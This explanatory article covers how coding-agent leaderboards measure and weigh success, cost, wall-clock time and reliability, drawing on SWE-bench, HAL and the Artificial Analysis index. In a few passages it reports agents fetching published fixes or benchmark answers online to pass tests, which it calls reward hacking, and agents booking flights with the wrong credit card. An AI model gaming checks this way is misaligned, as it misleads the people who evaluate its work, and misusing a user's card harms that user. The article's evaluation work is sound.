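# Designing a leaderboard for coding agents: how to measure and weigh success, cost, speed and reliability

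## What a coding-agent leaderboard measures

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands, so that it can work through a programming task over many steps. A leaderboard for coding agents is a public ranking of these agents on a shared set of tasks. Many of these leaderboards derive from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which took 2,294 resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and asked models to write the code change that would resolve each one. The best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. It had no tools and wrote its answer in one go after receiving some retrieved files.

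By September 2026 the best agents were passing about 97% of a screened subset of those tasks, and agents with success rates less than a percentage point apart differed thirteenfold in price. Success rate was the only number that mattered when every agent's was low, but leaderboard designers now have to decide what else to measure.

### One task from start to finish

Django is a web framework written in Python. Django user Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that two of the framework's checks accept a username that ends in a line break. The checks use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` also matches before a trailing line break. This report became the task django__django-11099.

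The evaluation starts with a container, an isolated machine image that holds the Django code from before the fix. The agent receives that code and the text of the report. In the minimal set-up documented by EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the model then issues shell commands to explore the code and edit files, and receives the output of each command before issuing the next. An agent on this task might search for the validator, reproduce the fault in a short script, change two lines and try the script again. It finishes by printing a marker followed by its patch, the list of changed lines. A run is one such attempt, from the first prompt to the final result.

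The verifier then decides whether the run succeeded. A verifier can be a set of tests, a written rubric or a judge (often another language model). SWE-bench uses tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups: tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and regression tests that passed before and must still pass. The original benchmark had a median of 51 regression tests per task. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a run fails if any test fails, so a partial fix earns no credit.

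Django's developers fixed the bug by replacing `$` with `\Z` in both patterns. Grosse had also suggested changing the opening `^` to `\A`, and a developer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically here. Either patch should therefore pass, because the tests check only the code's behavior. The success rate is the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over the tasks.

In Terminal-Bench, another common benchmark, agents compile programs, train models or configure systems. Its tasks are structured in much the same way. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task as an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution.

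Passing the tests does not guarantee that a patch is good enough to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. METR adds that the agents had no chance to respond to review, as a human contributor would. Agents can also pass the verifier without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models internet access, and 312 of 439 runs fetched the published fix from GitHub. Of the runs that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that did not use the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and cut off internet access.

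### What a row stands for

The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, stored state, and verification. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and model together.

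The archived table on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists some models in more than one harness. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 88.6% of the tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single shell tool, at $1.92 and 9 minutes 27 seconds per task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the same model passed 85.8% at $0.67 and 2 minutes 15 seconds per task. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory.

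Researchers disagree about how much of such a gap comes from the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026), on coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench vary by 20 points or more across harnesses. Liu and Han object that almost all such figures come from running each combination of model and harness once. To see how much scores vary when nothing changes, they ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs for five of the models in all three harnesses and for the other two in Claude Code only. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Changing the model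 altered 26%.

OpenCode, however, trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently in part because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost anywhere from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found the same pattern in a smaller experiment. Success rates were within 8 points of each other, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, though they note that the harnesses may count tokens differently. Liu and Han's experiment is better designed, and their results suggest that the harness affects spending considerably but affects success mainly in particular pairings of harness and model. The harness is still worth naming in every row,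 since nobody can predict the direction of its effect from the harness alone. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which compared Claude Code with Codex on scientific work, also found that the harness's effect changed with the model.

Each row should also specify the agent's settings. The most visible one is reasoning effort, which controls how much computation a model uses for thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists each level as its own row and calls a row "an agent variant, not a model". Cursor's benchmark, which Epoch AI republishes, also has a separate row for each level for most models.

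Settings less visible than the harness can affect scores more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477. On the 45 hardest tasks, Vals AI's percentages work out to 40 solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han used the same model release and harness, but without network access, and counted 22. No change of harness in their study made a difference close to 18 tasks. Network access is an obvious possible cause, though step limits or software versions may also have differed.

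Leaderboards handle this in two ways. The main SWE-bench board ranks whole systems, from simple loops to ones that make several attempts and review them. Its separate "bash only" board aims to compare models, and Vals AI likewise gave nearly every model the same single-tool harness, but these results still describe how each model performs in that particular harness.

### Four axes

An axis is a measured quantity used to compare agents. The first is success rate, in percent, which helps people decide whether to give an agent a certain kind of work at all. It also gives an initial estimate of how much of that work a person will have to redo.

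Cost is measured in dollars and in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It matters for budgeting because an agent that is affordable for one difficult bug may be too expensive for ten thousand routine ones. Leaderboards usually report cost per task, the average spending per run, whether or not the run succeeded. Cost per success divides total spending by the number of successful runs, so it includes the money spent on failed runs.

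A model can use more tokens than another and still cost less. On Vals AI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 512,000 tokens per task and cost $1.15, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 764,000 and cost $0.10. Part of the reason is that vendors discount repeated input by different amounts. The harness resends the conversation so far to the model at every step, so nearly all the input is repeated text, which vendors charge for at a reduced "cached" price. Liu and Han found that one vendor charged 28.7% of the full input price for this text and another charged 3.3%. Prices also change after publication, so Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard lets readers enter their own.

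Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a run, including model responses and tool calls, measured in seconds or minutes per task. It determines whether a developer can wait for the answer or should queue the work overnight. GLM 5.3 Flash passed 92.0% of Vals AI's tasks for two cents each but took 1 hour 4 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 93.0% for four cents each and took 3 minutes 21 seconds per task. Times from different leaderboards should be compared with some care because evaluators start and stop the clock at different points. Vals AI starts it at the model's first step. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Spanish edition of its results page, excludes the time spent starting the environment and running the verifier.

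Reliability describes how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has an even chance on every task. A team can learn which jobs to give the first agent. It can benefit from retries with the second if it can recognise a good result, but it cannot leave that agent unattended on any job. Reliability therefore helps a team decide how much supervision an agent needs. A leaderboard can report it as the spread between repeated runs in percentage points, or as the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) or that all of them do (pass^k). In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each run gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time.

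### When success stops separating the leaders

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, after software engineers had screened out unclear or unfair ones. Vals AI has since archived its leaderboard for this subset because scores had saturated. These were the top three on 1 September 2026, all in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Duration per task |
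|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 1.09 million | 9 min 37 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | 764,040 | 4 min 0 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 512,390 | 3 min 2 s |

The three agents solved 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks, so four tasks separate first place from third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites measurements in which identical repeat runs on this benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Agents this close to the ceiling probably vary less, since there are few tasks left for them to fail, but a 0.8-point gap with only one score per agent is weak evidence for a ranking. The agents differ much more in cost and speed. Running all 500 tasks costs about $645 with the first agent and about $50 with the second, and the third finishes a task in less than a third of the time the first takes.

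It is also unclear what the last few points of success measure. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks. Some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions. An agent that fails only 15 tasks overall must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Strong models may guess some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but they may also remember the solutions. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some fixes or task texts from training. Given only the identifier of the Django task above, Gemini 3 Flash recited its description and fix.

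### Three ways to show several axes

The simplest presentation is a table with one column per axis, like Vals AI's. Readers have to work out the trade-offs row by row, and the sort order looks like an overall ranking. Claude Opus 5 comes first when the table is sorted by success, but only 13 of the 88 rows list a higher cost.

A plot usually sets success against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent dominates. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis shown and better on at least one. A two-axis plot leaves out other measures that can change which agents are on the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro dominates GPT-5.6 Sol on success and cost, but GPT-5.6 Sol is faster, so adding time as an axis puts it back on the frontier. The frontier line also doesn't show how close the agents just behind it came, or whether a repeat run would have put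 them in front.

A composite score combines several measurements into one number using a stated formula. Artificial Analysis averages three benchmarks with equal weight and reports cost and time separately; other schemes include cost or time in the formula. The single number hides each agent's strengths and weaknesses, so an agent that is good at answering questions about code but poor at terminal work can tie with one that is the reverse. It also hides a judgement about how to trade one measurement against another, such as how many dollars a point of success is worth, and readers may judge this very differently.

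## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: success plotted against cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that nobody should rank agents by success without also controlling for cost. They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, and compared them with very simple baselines.

The published agents all write a solution, run it against example tests and do something elaborate if it fails. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores alternative solutions. The baselines rely on the example tests in the problem description. "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five times in all. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small,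 cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, with GPT-4 as the last resort. These are averages over five runs of the whole benchmark:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
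| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming came within 0.1 points of LDB for less than 40% of the money. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than a single call to GPT-4. One elaborate design was good value. A version of LDB in which GPT-4 wrote the code and GPT-3.5 debugged it reached 91.0% for $2.19. But when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the 2023 versions of the models, LATS again scored lower than warming (83.5% against 90.6%) and cost 93 times as much.

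Their case for controlling cost applies even to researchers who don't care about money. Calling the model more often can raise the success rate, so a higher score alone isn't evidence of a better design. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. The developers of the three agents had not compared them with retrying, so they could not know whether debugging and reflection had raised the success rate more than extra attempts would have.

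HumanEval suits retrying because the agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. On SWE-bench the tests are hidden, so the agent has to devise its own check. Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging and reflection may prove useful on harder tasks like these. That would change the ranking of the agents, but a leaderboard would still need the cost column to show it.

Kapoor and colleagues also argued for measuring cost in dollars rather than compute or parameter counts. A researcher comparing training methods may reasonably prefer those measures because prices change, but a buyer pays in dollars. Mistral had promoted a model with a chart that measured cost by active parameters (those the model uses to process each token). On that chart, its older Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues asked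 evaluators to publish token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers could apply current prices.

Once cost is on the chart, developers can try to reduce it. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the Princeton group searched for prompts that were short as well as effective. This cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the one-off cost of the search after roughly 1,300 questions. Leaderboards normally count only the cost of the runs, so an agent that was expensive to tune can look as cheap as one that needed no tuning.

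### How the leaderboard works

The group then built a leaderboard on these principles. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Two of the benchmarks test coding: a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and USACO, a set of competition problems. The other seven cover web navigation, scientific work and airline customer service. The leaderboard varies the harness as well as the model and the benchmark, which was rare. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

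To enter an agent, a developer wraps it in a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The evaluation software can start a separate machine for each task, run the agent there, log every call to a model and grade the result. With hundreds of machines working at once, an evaluation takes hours instead of weeks. The leaderboard calculates dollar costs from the logged token counts and the prices on 24 September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

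Even with a common system, it was hard to keep the results comparable. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, could by default send successive calls to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions. Some agents hit a provider's rate limit and failed silently, and the system marked their answers wrong.

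The team also used a language model to search the logs for misbehaviour. It found that some agents had looked up benchmark answers online. It also found that a harness supplied with the customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its prompts, and the team threw out those results after spending about $1,000 on them. Some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A success rate doesn't show how harmful a failure was, because an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's card details both score zero.

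### Building the frontier

The leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page lists 33 agents, with the number of the 50 tasks each solved and the total cost. The first step in building the frontier is to sort them by cost and go through the list from the cheapest, keeping every agent that solves more tasks than all the cheaper ones. Seven agents remain, and none of them dominates another:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Tasks solved | Success rate | Total cost | Best mixture at the same cost |
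|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0% | $4.16 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 24% | $4.72 | on the frontier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (high) | 22 | 44% | $65.31 | on the frontier |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23 | 46% | $162.93 | 50.9% |
| o4-mini (high) | 25 | 50% | $248.46 | 56.9% |
| o4-mini (low) | 27 | 54% | $259.20 | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high) | 36 | 72% | $463.90 | on the frontier |

The leaderboard marks only three of the seven as Pareto optimal. This is because the Princeton group uses a stricter definition than the usual one. They point out that an operator can choose between two agents at random for each task. If agent A has success rate s_A and cost c_A, agent B has s_B and c_B, and the operator picks A with probability p, then on average

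- success rate = p × s_A + (1 − p) × s_B
- cost = p × c_A + (1 − p) × c_B

As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line between the two agents on the chart. An agent below such a line does worse than a mixture that costs the same. The second step is therefore to draw the convex hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over the top of the points, and drop every agent below it. This removes GPT-5, which solves 46% of tasks for $162.93. Sending 24.5% of tasks to Sonnet and the rest to Haiku costs the same on average and solves 50.9%. Both versions of o4-mini fall below the same line.

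The last step adds the origin, the point with no cost and no success, because a user can always decide not to run an agent. This removes DeepSeek R1, which cost $4.16 and solved nothing but would otherwise have been on the frontier as the cheapest agent. The slope of a line from the origin to an agent is the number of successes per dollar, so the first agent on the frontier is always the one with the lowest cost per success. Here that is Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 39 cents per solved task.

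### What a random mixture delivers

The mixture of Haiku and Sonnet achieves the right average only over many tasks. A developer with one bug gets either Haiku, at about $1.31 and a 44% chance of success, or Sonnet, at about $9.28 and a 72% chance. If the developer can spend at most $5 on the bug, the mixture will usually exceed that limit when it selects Sonnet. GPT-5 averages $3.26 per task and may be the best choice available, but the leaderboard does not mark it as optimal.

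The argument works much better for a team with many tasks, which can split them between models in fixed proportions instead of making a random draw for each one. If it has 50 similar tasks, it can run 12 of them, chosen at random, through Sonnet and the other 38 through Haiku. It would expect to spend about $161 and solve about 25, slightly better than GPT-5 on both counts. The hull is also right for anyone who values each solved task at a fixed sum. Moving from Gemini to Haiku costs about $6 for each additional task solved, and moving from Haiku to Sonnet costs about $28. Haiku is therefore the best choice for someone who would pay $10 for a solved task, and Sonnet for someone who would pay $40. GPT-5 is not the best choice at any value.

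Random mixing is also a rather poor way to combine agents. The escalation baseline from 2024 calls the expensive model only after cheaper ones have failed. It solved 85.0% of the HumanEval problems, while a random mixture of GPT-3.5 and the warming baseline with the same average cost would have solved about 76%. Where an agent can check its own work, a team can do better than the hull. A leaderboard could serve both kinds of reader by showing the hull and marking the undominated agents beneath it.

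A more serious weakness is that most points on the charts have no error estimate, because Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most agents. In the table above, o4-mini at low effort would join the frontier if it solved two more tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, one of two agents on this board with a second run, scored 54% in one run and 68% in the other. The board lists the average, 61%, but the home page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) lists 68%. The 2024 paper was more cautious and removed an agent from the frontier only if another was significantly better on both success and cost, but that rule requires repeated runs.

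The leaderboard is also known to overstate costs for SWE-Agent, one of its two harnesses. SWE-Agent reuses cached input, but the leaderboard prices all of its input at the full rate. Sonnet's $463.90 is therefore too high. Correcting the prices would make the line from Haiku to Sonnet steeper, but it would also move any other SWE-Agent entries to the left.

### What the 2025 results showed

The published findings cover models from 2025 and earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. Spending more seldom put a model on the frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of research papers. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier.

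Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven of the nine frontiers, more than any other model. GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort followed with four each, and DeepSeek R1 had none. The frontier always starts with the agent that has the lowest cost per success, even if it solves few tasks, and an agent using a very cheap model has a good chance of taking that spot. Gemini was on the SWE-bench frontier despite failing 38 of the 50 tasks. Counting frontier appearances therefore rewards low cost as much as success, which makes the count a poor overall ranking.

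The frontier changed when Kapoor and colleagues plotted success against tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the dollar frontier for only one, because it used fairly few tokens but its vendor charged a lot for each. Prices can also change quickly. For example, OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release. A price cut doesn't make a token chart out of date, but buyers still need to know what the work will cost in dollars, so publishing both charts, as the leaderboard does, seems right.

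Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave an equal or lower success rate. In their abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would still come out equal or lower by chance. The result is decent evidence that extra effort did not reliably help these models, but weak evidence that it harmed them. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant a limit of only 4,096 thinking tokens.

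Higher effort does not always cost more, either. On the SWE-bench board, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent solved 72% of the tasks for $464 at high effort, and 68% for $506 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap in success may be due to chance. A model that thinks longer at each step may need fewer steps, and only measuring total cost would reveal any saving.

### How much the harness matters

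On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness solved 42.3% of the tasks for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness solved 40.0% for $1,577, about nine times as much. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an example of how a harness can affect cost. However, the two agents also use different models at different prices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the harness. Other results on the same benchmark are better evidence that the pairing of model and harness matters, since Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct.

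The coding results allow a cleaner test, because they include the same models in two harnesses. SWE-Agent is designed for repairing code, while the team's own "generalist" harness uses the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort solved 72% of the tasks for $464 in SWE-Agent and 40% for $96 in the generalist harness. The specialised harness solved more tasks in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Neither harness dominated the other for Sonnet, and a leaderboard that tested only one would have given a misleading picture of the model.

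These gaps are much larger than the ones Liu and Han found between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, where changing the harness usually affected results no more than repeating a run did. This is probably because they compared three capable coding harnesses, whereas the Princeton generalist was a general-purpose tool that handled code repair badly. A weak harness can make a model perform much worse, but the differences among good ones may be small.

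CORE-Bench Hard shows how quickly a harness can become the limiting factor. Princeton University reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the harness the team had been using. In Claude Code it scored 77.8% for $87. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. The best CORE-Agent entry on the home page used the older Opus 4.1 and scored 51.1% for $412. Part of the improvement over that entry must come from the newer model, and almost 18 points come from the grading corrections.

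In their 2026 experiment, Vats and Golev tried to isolate the harness's effect on cost. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks, for 300 runs in all. With Qwen, the Goose harness solved 48% of the tasks and used about 28,000 tokens per solved task. OpenCode solved 50% and used about 1,150,000 tokens per solved task, the fortyfold difference in their headline.

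That figure is probably too large. Goose took about 18 turns per task, so its total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent resends the conversation each turn, and 750 tokens would hardly hold the instructions alone. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a field that gives only a total, while the other two harnesses report prompt, output and cached tokens, so Goose's total may leave out most of its input. Despite including a caveat about token counts, they tell readers to expect about 40 times the spending. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands, the third harness, is safer because both count tokens in the same way. Their success rates were equal with each model, but OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. That difference is still large enough to decide which harness a team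 should use.

### A later frontier for coding agents

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, May 2026) includes a cost frontier for newer models. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring existing code. The verifier combines automatic checks with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model applies to the agent's work. For test-writing tasks, for instance, the evaluators replace the code under test with an empty stub and check that the agent's tests fail.

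The cost chart covers the question-answering and test-writing tasks, with three runs per task and 642 runs per model. Three models form the frontier:

| Model | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about $0.35 | about 15% | about $2.30 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | about $1.15 | about 35% | about $3.30 |
| GPT 5.4 | about $1.90 | about 40% | about $4.75 |

The frontier flattens towards the top, as it did on the Princeton board. Going from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT 5.3 Codex costs about $4 for each additional success, and going from there to GPT 5.4 costs about $15. On this chart, GPT 5.4 dominates Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.3 Codex dominates Claude Sonnet 4.6.

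Opus 4.7 may not always be the worse purchase. The chart leaves out the restructuring tasks, where Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 48.6% and GPT 5.4 in Codex solved 44.3%. An agent can't be dominated by one with a lower success rate, whatever it costs, so GPT 5.4 would not dominate Opus on those tasks. The benchmark has only 70 of them and the lead could be chance, but the example shows that the choice of tasks can change which agents are on the frontier.

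Raghavendra and colleagues also ran four models both in their vendors' own harnesses and in mini-SWE-agent. All four did better in the vendor's harness, by 1.5 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 5.5 points (GPT 5.4). With GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, the vendors' harnesses made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls as mini-SWE-agent. They may therefore have cost more to run, but Raghavendra and colleagues do not publish a cost for each harness.

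### Why there is no time axis

The Princeton leaderboard has no column for wall-clock time, even though the evaluation software records it. Running many agents in parallel makes the evaluations practical but distorts the timings. When hundreds of agents call the same provider at once, they hit rate limits and have to wait, and the time also depends on how fast the machines start and how busy the servers are. A developer running one agent would not see those delays. Kapoor and colleagues judged that they could defend the timings only if they ran the tasks one after another, which would take weeks, so they planned to time a small sample that way instead.

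A partial alternative is to add up the response times of all the model calls an agent makes, as the group did for the 2024 paper. This total leaves out machine start-up but still includes any slowness at the provider. Even this rough measure can expose a serious problem, as with LATS using GPT-3.5, which needed more than two hours on some HumanEval problems and had not finished one of them after five hours. A leaderboard that publishes times should state how many runs were in progress at once, since readers otherwise cannot tell whether an agent was slow or was slowed down by the other runs.

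The leaderboard has grown to 26,597 runs, but Princeton University has paused adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. The newest models on its SWE-bench board date from October 2025. The best agent there solved 72% of the tasks at a cost of $9.28 per task, calculated without the discount for cached input. By September 2026, Vals AI listed an agent that solved 96.4% of the full 500 tasks at $0.10 per task.

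## The Artificial Analysis index: a success score with cost and time beside it

The Coding Agent Index, a leaderboard run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers recent agents. It ranks them by a single success score and shows cost, tokens and wall-clock time on separate charts. The company launched the index in May 2026 and had revised it seven times by November.

For version 2.1, the current one, Artificial Analysis runs each agent three times on each of 322 tasks, which makes 966 runs. The tasks come from three benchmarks:

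| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Score for one run | Share of the index per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 0, or 70–100% | 0.25% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Completes jobs in a terminal | 66 | Pass or fail | 0.51% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Answers questions about a codebase | 124 | Pass or fail | 0.27% |

The company averages the three runs of each task, then averages the tasks within each benchmark. The index is the plain average of the three results:

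index = (FrontierCode + Terminal-Bench + SWE-Atlas) / 3

Cost and time come from the same runs but do not enter the formula. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led an earlier version of the index in early September 2026, with 70 points. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 67, about the same as Claude Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, but several of its effort levels were on the Pareto frontier for cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

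### How much one task counts

Each benchmark contributes a third of the index, so a task in a benchmark of n tasks has a weight of 1/(3n). One Terminal-Bench task therefore counts as much as two FrontierCode tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks make up 20% of the tasks but 33% of the score.

This can decide who comes first. Here are two invented agents, ranked once with equal weight for each benchmark and once with equal weight for each task:

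| Agent | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas | Equal benchmarks | Equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 45 | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| B | 58 | 52 | 52 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

Agent A wins under the index's rule because it is good at terminal work. Agent B wins if every task counts the same.

Neither weighting is an obvious default. Weighting tasks equally would give the most influence to the benchmark with the most tasks. Weighting benchmarks equally suits a developer who divides their work evenly between changing code, running terminal jobs and asking questions, and few developers work like that. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a broader measure of language models, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted benchmarks unequally, giving FrontierCode 15% and Terminal-Bench 10%. The company also publishes the score for each benchmark, so a team that mostly wants patches can recalculate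 the coding index with its own weights.

A benchmark's influence also depends on how widely the agents' scores differ. If every agent scored 50% on a benchmark, it could not affect the ranking, whatever its weight. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, a range of 10.7 points, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, a range of 27.8 points. With a weight of one third, those ranges are worth 3.6 and 9.3 points in the index. When Artificial Analysis moved to the newer version in November, FrontierCode probably became much more influential even though its weight stayed the same. The exact effect may differ because Artificial Analysis chooses its own judge for grading.

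A single benchmark can also drive a change in the index while the other two move the opposite way. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas than GPT-6.1 Sol, which alone would have lowered its index score by 4.7 points. Its index score fell by only 3, so its combined score on the other two benchmarks must have risen by about 5 points. A team that never asks agents to explain code might well prefer the newer model despite its lower index score.

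### What counts as success

On FrontierCode, a patch has to do more than pass the tests. Developers who work on the open-source projects wrote the tasks and set criteria for whether they would merge a change. This addresses METR's finding that many passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were not fit to merge. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a run that fails any of them scores zero. For example, a task might describe a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, and an agent that fixes only the reported instance can fail a blocking criterion. A run that meets all the blocking criteria gets at least 70%, and the non-blocking criteria determine the rest.

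A FrontierCode score is therefore not quite a success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in Cognition's evaluation, which means that between 45.5% and 65% of its runs passed the blocking checks, depending on whether its acceptable patches all earned full marks, all earned the minimum, or fell in between. An agent can also rank below one that produces fewer but better acceptable patches. An agent that passes the blocking checks in 60% of runs, always with the minimum mark, scores 42%, while one that passes them in 45% of runs, always with full marks, scores 45%. Someone who plans to review and tidy every patch might prefer the agent with the lower score.

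SWE-Atlas is stricter because an answer must meet every criterion to pass, and one that misses a single criterion scores the same as one that is completely wrong. Its 124 questions have 1,306 criteria, an average of about 10.5 each, so small changes in completeness have large effects on the score. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, independently of the others, it will pass about 60% of the questions (0.95^10). If that chance falls to 92.5%, it will pass about 46%. This 14-point drop is the same size as GPT-6.2 Sol's, and Artificial Analysis did find that this model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Until July 2026 the company gave partial credit, which would have made such a drop look much smaller.

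GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, is the judge for both rubrics. For SWE-Atlas, it votes five times on each criterion. Repeated votes even out random errors, but they would not correct a consistent preference for one vendor's style of answer. This matters because the index ranks OpenAI's agents against its competitors' agents.

### Errors and refusals

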